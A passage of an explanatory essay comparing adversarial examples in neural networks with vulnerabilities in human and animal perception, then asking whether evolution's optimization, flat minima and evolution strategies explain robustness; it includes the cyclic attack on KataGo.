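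If people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, people's accuracy would be 96.5% and the network's 79.5%. So part of the apparent gap between networks and people arises because networks are scored against labels that no longer fit some of the pictures, but most of the gap remains when those pictures are removed.

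The close match at 90% could be a coincidence. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and they also mislabelled roughly one in ten of the same 2,629 pictures before the attack. More importantly, the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not these three people. Their 90.5% is therefore at best an upper limit on human robust accuracy, and measuring the real figure would require searching for changes that fool humans.

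## Whether animal and human perception has the same weakness

Changes that fool people are much harder to search for than changes that fool a network. A white-box attack on a person would require the strengths of the connections in that person's brain, which nobody can measure. Researchers therefore have to use weaker methods on brains than on networks, so an attack on a brain may fail only because the method is too weak.

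People and other animals misperceive some things. In the reverse-phi illusion, for example, a pattern swaps dark for light as it moves, and both people and flies see it moving in the wrong direction. But Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that illusions generally don't resemble small changes to ordinary pictures. Illusions therefore don't show whether perception has the weakness that adversarial examples expose in networks.

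### Attacks without the parameters

One substitute for a white-box attack is to compute a change to a picture that fools several networks, then show the altered picture to a person to see whether the effect transfers. Another is to record an animal's neurons, train a network to predict their activity, and attack that network.

Both methods work only as well as the network matches the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examined 14 networks fitted to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The networks predicted brain activity about equally well. But image changes of ℓ2 length 5, which people in a pilot test could not detect, drastically altered the predictions, while shuffled versions of the same changes had little effect. Changes designed for one standard network often failed to affect the others, so an attack built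 on a standard network mostly exploits that network's own peculiarities, which a brain is unlikely to share. Changes designed for adversarially trained networks transferred better to other networks.

*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes a direct test in a monkey. A standard network and an adversarially trained one of the same type predicted neurons' responses almost equally well, but pictures designed with the adversarially trained network controlled those neurons far more precisely. A brain can therefore appear more or less robust depending on which network researchers use to attack it.

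### Single sites in a monkey's visual cortex

The most thorough attack on neurons so far is by Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. Each site picks up the electrical spikes of several neighbouring neurons. For site *i*, they defined sensitivity as

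$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the site's response to picture *x* and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that the most effective change moves the response about as far as it normally varies between pictures. Dividing by *σ<sub>i</sub>* makes it possible to compare a site, which responds in spikes per second, with a unit in a network, whose output has no natural scale.

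Nobody can compute the most that a small change to a picture could alter a real neuron's response, so Guo and colleagues searched for it over six days. They started from an adversarially trained network and added random connections from one of its layers to 21 outputs, one for each recording site. Each day they used projected gradient descent to find the picture changes that should alter each output most. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures in random order, for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the spikes. Then they retrained the network on these responses and used it to attack a new set of pictures the next day. At the smallest attack size, the attacks changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second.

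By the end, the neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the matching layer of a standard network, which fits the common belief that brains are more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, even though the network units faced full white-box attacks and the neurons faced attacks from an imperfect model. The neurons' measured sensitivity is therefore a lower bound.

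At *ε* = 1, the changes were smaller than turning one pixel from black to white, which has length √3, or about 1.73. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether pairs of pictures were identical, and with changes of this size, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With changes of length 4, sites responded on average as strongly to pictures from their least preferred category as they normally did to pictures from their favourite. At length 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the favourite category.

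### From neurons to behaviour

The monkey in this experiment only had to keep its eyes on a point, so the results don't show that it mistook one object for another. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons.

A later brain area could correct for an attack on one site by adding up the signals of many. Suppose it adds up 100 sites, each of which varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 10, so an attack that moves one site by 3 moves the sum well within its normal range. But an attack that moved all 100 sites by 0.3 in the same direction would move the sum by 30. Measuring sites one at a time doesn't reveal whether such an attack exists.

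In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) steered the activity of groups of neural sites, typically ten at a time, in six experiments on three monkeys. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 pictures and fitted an adversarially trained network to them overnight. They then altered new pictures to push the group's activity in a chosen direction while changing it as little as possible in all other directions. On the second day they tested these pictures on the same animal.

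On average, activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, while a site's whole normal range covers about 4 standard deviations. This shift was 2.6 times the size of the side effects, after adjusting for the number of sites. When the target was a single site, some responses rose well above those that ordinary pictures produced. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second averaged 514. The model overestimated how far the neurons could be pushed, which suggests that it still differed from the real brain. It also predicted that no fixed change would work on every picture, so each picture needed its own.

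The changes were nearly imperceptible by eye, although the study did not test this formally. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, an attacker could change neurons' activity a lot without changing what the animal sees. However, they recorded from only about ten sites in an area with about 10 million neurons, and did not ask the monkeys to report what they saw.

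### Brief glimpses

Researchers can measure behaviour directly in experiments on people, but they have to decide what counts as a mistake, because the correct label usually comes from human judgment. If an altered picture of a cat looks like a dog to people, one could say either that the change fooled them or that the picture now shows a dog. Elsayed and colleagues treated the judgment of a person with unlimited time as correct and tested whether people made mistakes when they saw the picture only briefly.

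Researchers added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred pictures as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then computed changes that fooled all ten at once. Next, 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted further processing, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes altered each pixel value by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible and four times the usual attack size on CIFAR-10. As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern had the same amount of noise but almost no effect on networks.

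People made more mistakes with the targeted changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for what appears to be the same experiment. Another condition ruled out the possibility that the changes merely made pictures harder to see. Participants had to choose between cat and dog for an object that was neither, such as an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. They chose the intended label more often than chance.

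When people had no time limit, the changes rarely altered their answers. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain, which needs time to act, may make people more robust. But they point out that people with more time may be just as vulnerable to other changes that researchers can't find using networks without feedback.

### Small biases without a time limit

A person who picks the same label as a network may be guessing rather than seeing the object it names. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess how a network would label strange pictures, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that much of this agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and that having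 few labels to choose from made guessing easier. When they controlled for these and other details of the experimental design, agreement fell almost to chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues designed a test less affected by this kind of guessing. They made two altered versions of a picture, such as one of an omelette. Networks scored one version as more like a cat and the other as more like something else. Participants looked at both versions for as long as they wanted and picked the more cat-like one. In other blocks, they saw the same pairs but picked the version more like the other category. A general preference for the sharper or noisier picture could not explain choices that changed with the category they were asked about.

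Across 389 participants and changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels, people chose the intended version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even at 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If the change determines the answer on some trials and the rest are coin flips, it determined the answer on 4% of trials for people and about 71% for the network. Inattention probably lowers the human figure a little, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

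Despite this bias, participants made few errors when they simply labelled the altered pictures, so the omelette still looked like an omelette. The experiment shows that people respond slightly to some of the same faint patterns as networks do. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' claim that such patterns carry real information about the label, and suggests that people mostly rely on stronger evidence when they have it.

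### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by designing the changes with adversarially trained networks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With changes of ℓ2 length 30, about 90% of their answers differed from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same length designed with a standard network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real picture from the target category also had almost none. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so the effect didn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

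The sizes of the changes in these experiments are easier to compare when expressed as the typical (root mean square) change to each pixel value, as a share of the full brightness range:

| Experiment | Networks used to design the change | Size of change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Several networks | at most 0.8% | 52% choose the intended picture, against 50% by chance |
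| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | Adversarially trained network | at most 7.7% | About 90% of answers leave the original category |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten networks with added blur | 12.5% | Errors rise by 4 to 9 points over the flipped control |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the smaller changes that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used had a far greater effect than the larger ones in the 2018 experiment. At least part of the robustness people showed in earlier experiments was therefore due to poor attacks.

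People are nonetheless much more robust than standard networks, as far as anyone can tell. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network label a panda as a gibbon with a change of at most 0.7% per pixel value, about a tenth of the size that worked reliably on people. The gap between people and adversarially trained networks is smaller. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used one such network to design altered pictures, then tested them on people and on a second network of the same type. People needed about twice as large a change for the same effect. This may overstate their advantage, because the second network resembled the first more closely than a brain does.

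Here too, it is unclear which answers count as mistakes. Guo and colleagues note that changes longer than about 20 are large enough to add a new object to a picture, and a change of length 30 can add visible parts of a bird to a dog. If people label such a picture "bird", Bartoldson and colleagues' rule would discard it as invalid, so it is inconsistent to count the same answer as a human failure here. The experiment does show that a person's answer can depend on a change much smaller than the typical difference between two photographs, which has a length of about 130.

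### Pictures that divide robust networks

If adversarially trained networks can find changes that alter human perception, one might expect them to sort pictures into categories much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with controversial stimuli, which are pictures made so that two models disagree about them. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and an image generator, and assigned a different category to each classifier in a pair, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. A search program then adjusted the generator's input *u* to minimize

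$$L(u)=-\log p_1(A\mid x(u))-\log p_2(B\mid x(u))$$

where *x*(*u*) is the generated picture and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their assigned categories *A* and *B*. The loss is low only if both are confident in their different answers.

This produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people judged each one by choosing between its two categories. Each classifier predicted individual people's choices at chance, 48.6–51.3% of the time, on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3–54.5% of the time.

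The scores near 50% show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others, not that each was guessing. On every picture, the two classifiers being compared gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's answer. The average score across the four classifiers had to be 50%, however people answered. A single classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. In Reznik and colleagues' simulations, a classifier that truly matched people scored 85.5–87.9%.

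Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy didn't match people noticeably better. These results are compatible with those of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and many of the generated pictures probably lie farther away.

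The comparison is still biased in people's favour, because Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that classifiers disagree on, not pictures that people disagree on. Individual people may have weaknesses that would appear only if someone designed pictures for them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards testing this. They generated nearly 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits that were hard for networks to classify, and collected judgments from 246 people. A network tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group. They then used pairs of these personal networks to design digits that two particular people would read differently, and succeeded more often than a random baseline. But these digits were ambiguous from the start, so this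 is still far from a white-box attack on a person.

### Supernormal stimuli

Outside the laboratory, animals often respond wrongly to signals that exploit how they perceive. A gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes how herring gull chicks respond more strongly to a false beak with an exaggerated red spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds have chosen to sit on a giant cube-shaped "egg" instead of a normal one. Biologists call such exaggerated signals supernormal stimuli.

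A likely explanation resembles the theory that adversarial examples result from linearity. If a chick pecks more the redder the spot is, this rule works for every beak it would naturally meet. Selection would not put an upper limit on the response, because no real parent has a spot red enough for the limit to matter. An experimenter can then increase the response by making the spot redder than any real one.

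A cubical egg is a large change, however, so it more closely resembles the reverse kind of failure. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes this failure, in which a network keeps its answer despite a large and obvious change. Borji's network still labelled small pictures correctly, with almost complete confidence, when they had been largely replaced by coloured noise. A second network, trained separately, recognized only 48.5% of them, and in a pilot test, five people also did worse than the first network. Adversarial training didn't prevent this failure. Both the bird and the network respond to a few features of an object and tolerate drastic changes to the rest.

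### Cuckoos and mimics

Some species depend on deceiving others. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, and the young cuckoo pushes out the host's eggs or chicks. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports 276 known host species and says that a single week-old cuckoo can call as loudly as a whole brood of the host's young. The host parents keep feeding the cuckoo chick, which may grow to several times their own weight.

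Adult cuckoos deceive hosts too. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) report that oriental reed warblers left their nests more often after hearing a recording of a female cuckoo's call than after a male cuckoo's or a dove's. The female's call may work because it resembles that of a sparrowhawk, which preys on the warblers.

In mimicry, one species benefits by resembling something that another species responds to. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) gives examples from both predators and prey. Some spiders attract male moths by imitating the scent of female moths, and some harmless moths imitate the sounds of toxic ones to keep bats away. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), a machine-learning paper, applies the term "adversarial" to the eyespots that many animals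 use to confuse predators.

Like adversarial examples, these signals have been shaped by their effect on a particular receiver, in this case through selection. They can also fail to transfer to other receivers. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes playing cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows didn't bring more food, and the males brought less.

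The clearest difference is the size of the change. A mimic is a different object that reproduces a few important features, not a correctly recognized object with an imperceptible alteration. This may be because a natural signal has to work on many individuals, at different distances and in different light, and that variation would spoil a faint pattern tuned to one view. Elsayed and colleagues note that, similarly, attacks that have to fool many networks or work from many angles often make changes that look more meaningful to people. For example, one sticker that made networks classify images as a toaster had features that people also found toaster-like.

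Finding a way to fool a network can also be faster than evolving a way to fool an animal, because an attacker with the network's parameters can follow the gradient. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's program took less than five minutes to alter 100 pictures on a single graphics processor, even with up to 2,000 steps per picture. A cuckoo has no such access to its host's brain, and selection acts about once per generation, so 2,000 rounds would take a species that breeds once a year at least 2,000 years. Some of the search can happen within a single lifetime, though. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, when a young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo is moved to the nest of an unfamiliar host, it changes its begging calls until they closely match those of the host's own chicks, and it does so before it leaves the nest.

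A host that accepts a cuckoo's egg may be following the best rule available to it. Suppose cuckoos use 2% of nests, and a host with a cuckoo in its nest loses its whole brood of four. Throwing out odd-looking eggs would save hosts an average of 0.08 chicks per nest. But if they also threw out one of their own eggs in 10% of the nests without a cuckoo, they would lose an average of 0.098. Selection would then favour accepting every egg, even though in the worst case the host loses its whole brood, just as ordinary training favours fragile patterns that lower the average loss. Where cuckoos are more common, selection can favour rejecting odd-looking eggs instead. Many hosts have evolved such defences, and cuckoos have evolved better imitations in response, an arms race that works somewhat like adversarial training.

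## Whether the gap comes from the amount and kind of optimization

Cuckoos and their hosts have been adapting to each other for far longer than any network has trained. According to the optimization explanation, histories like this are why organisms are robust and networks are brittle. The explanation combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: evolution ran longer than training does, it searched differently, and it put organisms through harder tests.

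### More data and larger models

If duration were the main cause, networks should become much more robust with more training data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered test pictures in six broad ways, such as shifting the colours, laying translucent geometric patterns over the picture, or replacing photographs with artistic versions of the same objects. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. The alterations were visible and did not use the models' parameters, so the experiment is closer to a test of unfamiliar conditions than to a white-box attack.

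On average, models trained on ten times as much data had an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. On the fitted line, a model trained on 22 billion pictures still fails on about 23% of altered pictures, and halving that rate would take about 4,000 times as many training pictures.

Even 3.2 points may be too generous, because the models with more data also tended to have more parameters. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

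$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 137.7-0.46\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.5\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

so ten times as much data lowers the rate by only about half a point, and ten times as many parameters lowers it by 12.5. The 36 models also differed in architecture, training method and quality of data, which makes the split uncertain. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, the ones trained on more data were almost always more robust. But the most robust model of all, a version of DINOv2, had trained on only 142 million carefully selected pictures, and two models with about 155 times as many did slightly worse. A larger model is not a longer search, so the strong trend with size doesn't help the claim about duration. In adversarial training, too, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a ceiling near 90% however much data developers add.

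A much smaller intervention had a larger effect, but only against disturbances similar to those used in training. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet50, one of the smallest and least robust networks in the study, for three passes through its training pictures, with geometric patterns added to half of them. On pictures with a different and more severe pattern, the retrained network came closer to the accuracy of six human volunteers than two larger models did. But the retrained networks performed poorly when the patterns had new colours.

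### Go programs that lost to odd play

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent.

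The adversary won with what became known as the cyclic attack. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. They then trained new attackers against each program. A program plays better when it examines more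 positions before each move, so the table also gives that number.

| Program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these attackers used some version of the ring. The defences worked against the attacks used to train them, and they made new attacks harder to find. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. People find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against.

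Since the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and blind spots will rarely meet one that exploits them, and more games of the same kind don't change that. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar result in simpler games, including small versions of poker. When an adversary blocked the moves that mattered most to agents trained by self-play, the agents did badly, and further training didn't restore their performance.

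The weakness may have outlasted these experiments. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat top programs by playing chaotic, apparently senseless moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though this was a remark and not a controlled test. A better documented result from July 2026 has little to do with odd play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026), but he started each game with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that in the second game he simplified the position early and then carefully protected his lead.

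### Evolution's computation and the size of a genome

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution performed around 10<sup>41</sup> arithmetic operations. She took a guess at the processing rate of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment and multiplied it by about a billion years. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used perhaps 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so on this estimate evolution did about 200 trillion times as much computation. Such estimates are very uncertain. An earlier calculation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a range of 13 orders of magnitude for the computing power needed to repeat evolution in a year.

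These figures mostly count what animals' brains computed while the animals were alive, which is comparable to running a model on its training data. Only changes in the genome carried over to later generations, and a genome is small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. There are four kinds of base, so each holds two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of it. A language model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the whole genome. If evolution did perform 10<sup>41</sup> operations, that is more than 10<sup>31</sup> for every bit a human genome can hold.

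Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. If half of all offspring die before breeding, and genes alone determine which half, selection adds at most about one bit per generation. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that our ancestors' genomes had accumulated about 10<sup>8</sup> bits, or 12 megabytes, through selection since the Cambrian period began over 500 million years ago. Later work by the physicist David MacKay suggested that sexual reproduction can make this process much faster, but the number of letters in the genome still limits how much information it can hold.

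The total computation is therefore a poor guide to how much evolution "learned" about surviving disturbances. The genome's small size may matter more. It leaves no room for a separate response to every situation, so selection may favour compact rules that work in many of them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador proposed similarly in 2019 that the genome's limited capacity forces evolution to find general rules for wiring a brain. If that limit also explains some of organisms' robustness, this part of it comes from a constraint on evolution's search rather than from the length of the search.

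### Survival of the flattest

Evolution also differs from ordinary training in what it rewards. Offspring carry random mutations, so the long-term success of a genotype (a particular set of genes) depends on both its own fitness and that of its mutants. In what biologists call "survival of the flattest", a genotype that reproduces quickly but has unfit mutants can lose to a slower one whose mutants do nearly as well as their parents.

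Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for a simple version of this effect. Each genotype is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and fitness forms a bell-shaped hill with peak height *f* and width *s*. An offspring's position differs from its parent's by a random step of typical size *σ* in every dimension. The population settles into a cloud around the peak, and its numbers then multiply in each generation by

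$$\lambda = f\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2},\qquad \nu=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

Without mutation, *ν* is zero and *λ* equals *f*. As mutations get larger relative to the width of the peak, more offspring land on its slopes and *λ* falls.

Suppose there are ten dimensions, with one tall, narrow peak (height 2, width 1) and one low, broad peak (height 1, width 5). At a mutation size of 0.05, *ν* is 0.0025 for the tall peak and 0.0001 for the broad one. Their growth factors are 1.56 and 0.95, so selection favors the tall peak. At a mutation size of 0.5, *ν* is 0.25 for the tall peak and 0.01 for the broad one. Their growth factors are then 0.17 and 0.61, so selection favors the broad peak. The growth factors are equal at a mutation size of about 0.17. Only their relative sizes matter, because the model leaves the population's absolute size to outside factors such as food.

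For mutations that are small compared with the peak, the formula is close to

$$\lambda\approx f\,e^{-d\sigma/(2s)}$$

The number of dimensions therefore matters as much as the size of the mutations. With 1,000 dimensions instead of ten, the broad peak would win at any mutation size above about 0.0017. But the model may overstate selection for flatness in organisms with thousands of genes, because it changes every dimension in every offspring, whereas a real offspring usually inherits only a few new mutations.

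### Digital organisms and viruses

The biologist Claus Wilke and colleagues showed the effect in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They evolved two descendants from each of twelve ancestors, one at a low mutation rate and one at a high rate. The low-rate descendant copied itself faster, but the high-rate descendant won when the two competed at a high enough mutation rate.

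Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the reversal, but found that the mutation rate at which it happened depended on an arbitrary detail, the random priorities that the programs receive at the start. When they drew new priorities for each competition, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome per generation. RNA viruses have some of the highest mutation rates in nature, usually about one or fewer by the same measure, and microbes with DNA genomes have roughly 0.003. If living things resemble the digital ones in this respect, natural mutation rates are mostly too low for the effect to matter.

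Artificially high mutation rates can produce robustness in real viruses. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Population A contained the fastest-growing variants but also many very unfit ones, while fitness varied much less in population B. The researchers then repeatedly let single viruses found new populations, which allows harmful mutations to build up because selection has little to choose from. They estimated that a typical harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in A as in B.

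When the two populations competed under normal conditions, A won. Adding a drug that causes mutations steadily shifted the balance toward B, which won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second such drug also shifted the competition in B's favour. Other explanations are possible, such as B being better at keeping the drug out of its genes, but B still had more mutations than A after treatment.

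The experiment shows that selection can favour mutational robustness directly, but it compares only two populations and needed drugs to produce the effect. Biologists also disagree about how much the effect helps viruses resist such drugs in practice (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011, *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*). A population does not always have to move to a lower peak. In simulations by Mehra and Hintze (2024, *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*), organisms could stay on a tall, narrow peak if they evolved simpler genetics, with fewer genes affecting each trait and fewer traits depending on each gene.

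### Flat minima in gradient training

Trained networks have something similar. A flat minimum is a setting of the parameters around which small changes barely raise the error. Suppose someone adds random noise of typical size *σ* to every parameter of a network at a minimum. The expected loss is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\sigma\xi)\big]\approx L(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_i$$

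where *ξ* is the random noise before scaling and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the curvature of the loss in the direction of parameter *i*. Compare a sharp minimum with loss 0.10 and total curvature 1,000 with a flat one with loss 0.12 and total curvature 10. With noise of size 0.001, the sharp one is still better, at 0.1005 against 0.1200. With noise of size 0.01, its loss rises to 0.15 while the flat one's hardly changes. The ranking flips as it did for the two fitness peaks.

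Ordinary training adds no noise to the parameters, so it does not directly favor the flat minimum. But its steps are noisy because each uses only a small random batch of examples. According to the flat minima hypothesis, this noise moves networks out of sharp minima and into flat ones, where they also perform better on new data. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, cite experiments that support the hypothesis and others that contradict it. They suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy, where several parts of a network recognize the same feature, than with performance on new data.

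A well-known objection, raised by Laurent Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that flatness depends on how a network's weights express its function. In many networks, multiplying the weights in one layer by ten and dividing those in the next by ten leaves every output unchanged but greatly changes the curvature. The same function can therefore sit at a sharp minimum or a flat one.

Kucharavy and colleagues also show that the two kinds of search can converge. They study simple evolutionary algorithms that try random changes to a network and keep the best one. As the number of tries grows and the changes shrink, the best change approaches the direction of the gradient. Under those conditions, replacing gradient training with mutation and selection would make little difference.

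Flatness also doesn't guarantee protection against adversarial examples, although the two are related. If a network's first layer multiplies a picture *x* by a weight matrix *W*, then for any change *δ* to the picture there is a change to the weights with exactly the same effect:

$$\left(W+\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x = W(x+\delta)$$

A network that could withstand every small change to its weights, on every picture, would therefore also withstand small targeted changes to the picture. But a minimum counts as flat if random changes to the weights do little harm on average, and that average can easily be low even when changes in one particular direction are harmful. Consistent with this, Dongxian Wu and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained networks became more robust when training also included the most harmful small changes to the weights.

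### Evolution strategies and a simulated walker

Evolution strategies are training methods that make selection for flatness explicit. At each step, the training program creates many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, measures how well each one performs, and moves the original toward the noise that worked best. The quantity it maximizes is the average performance of the whole cloud of noisy copies:

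$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta+\sigma\xi)\big]$$

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied what this objective does to a network. They began with a doughnut-shaped fitness landscape, in which a ring of high fitness surrounds a hole where fitness is zero. With enough noise, the method centred its cloud of noisy copies over the hole. The centre itself had zero fitness, but the copies' average fitness was highest there because most of them landed on the ring.

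They then trained a network of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. The genetic algorithm mutates a population of networks and keeps the best 5%, so it resembles natural selection more closely than the evolution strategy does. TRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that follows a gradient and adds no noise to the parameters. After ten runs of each, they took networks that walked about equally well, added random noise to their weights 1,000 times, and divided the median score with noise by the score without it.

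The networks from the evolution strategy tolerated the noise best, as expected, since they had trained with noise of the same size. TRPO came second. The genetic algorithm produced the least tolerant networks, even when they were tested with its own mutations, which were roughly nine times smaller than the noise. It also needed 62.5 million trial walks, compared with 1 million for the evolution strategy. So mutation and selection didn't produce robustness by themselves, and neither did more trials. The evolution strategy did better because its objective averages over noisy copies of a network, whereas the genetic algorithm scored each network as it was.

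This was one task with one fairly small network, and Lehman and colleagues left open whether tolerance of weight changes would also help with other kinds of noise or with new opponents. This tolerance may also fade in larger models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) applies evolution strategies to language models with billions of parameters and analyses how much noise such models can take. If the noise per parameter shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the number of parameters *d* grows, the method ends up following the ordinary gradient. If the noise is too large, training can become unstable. The range in which an evolution strategy is both stable and clearly different from gradient training may therefore be narrow.

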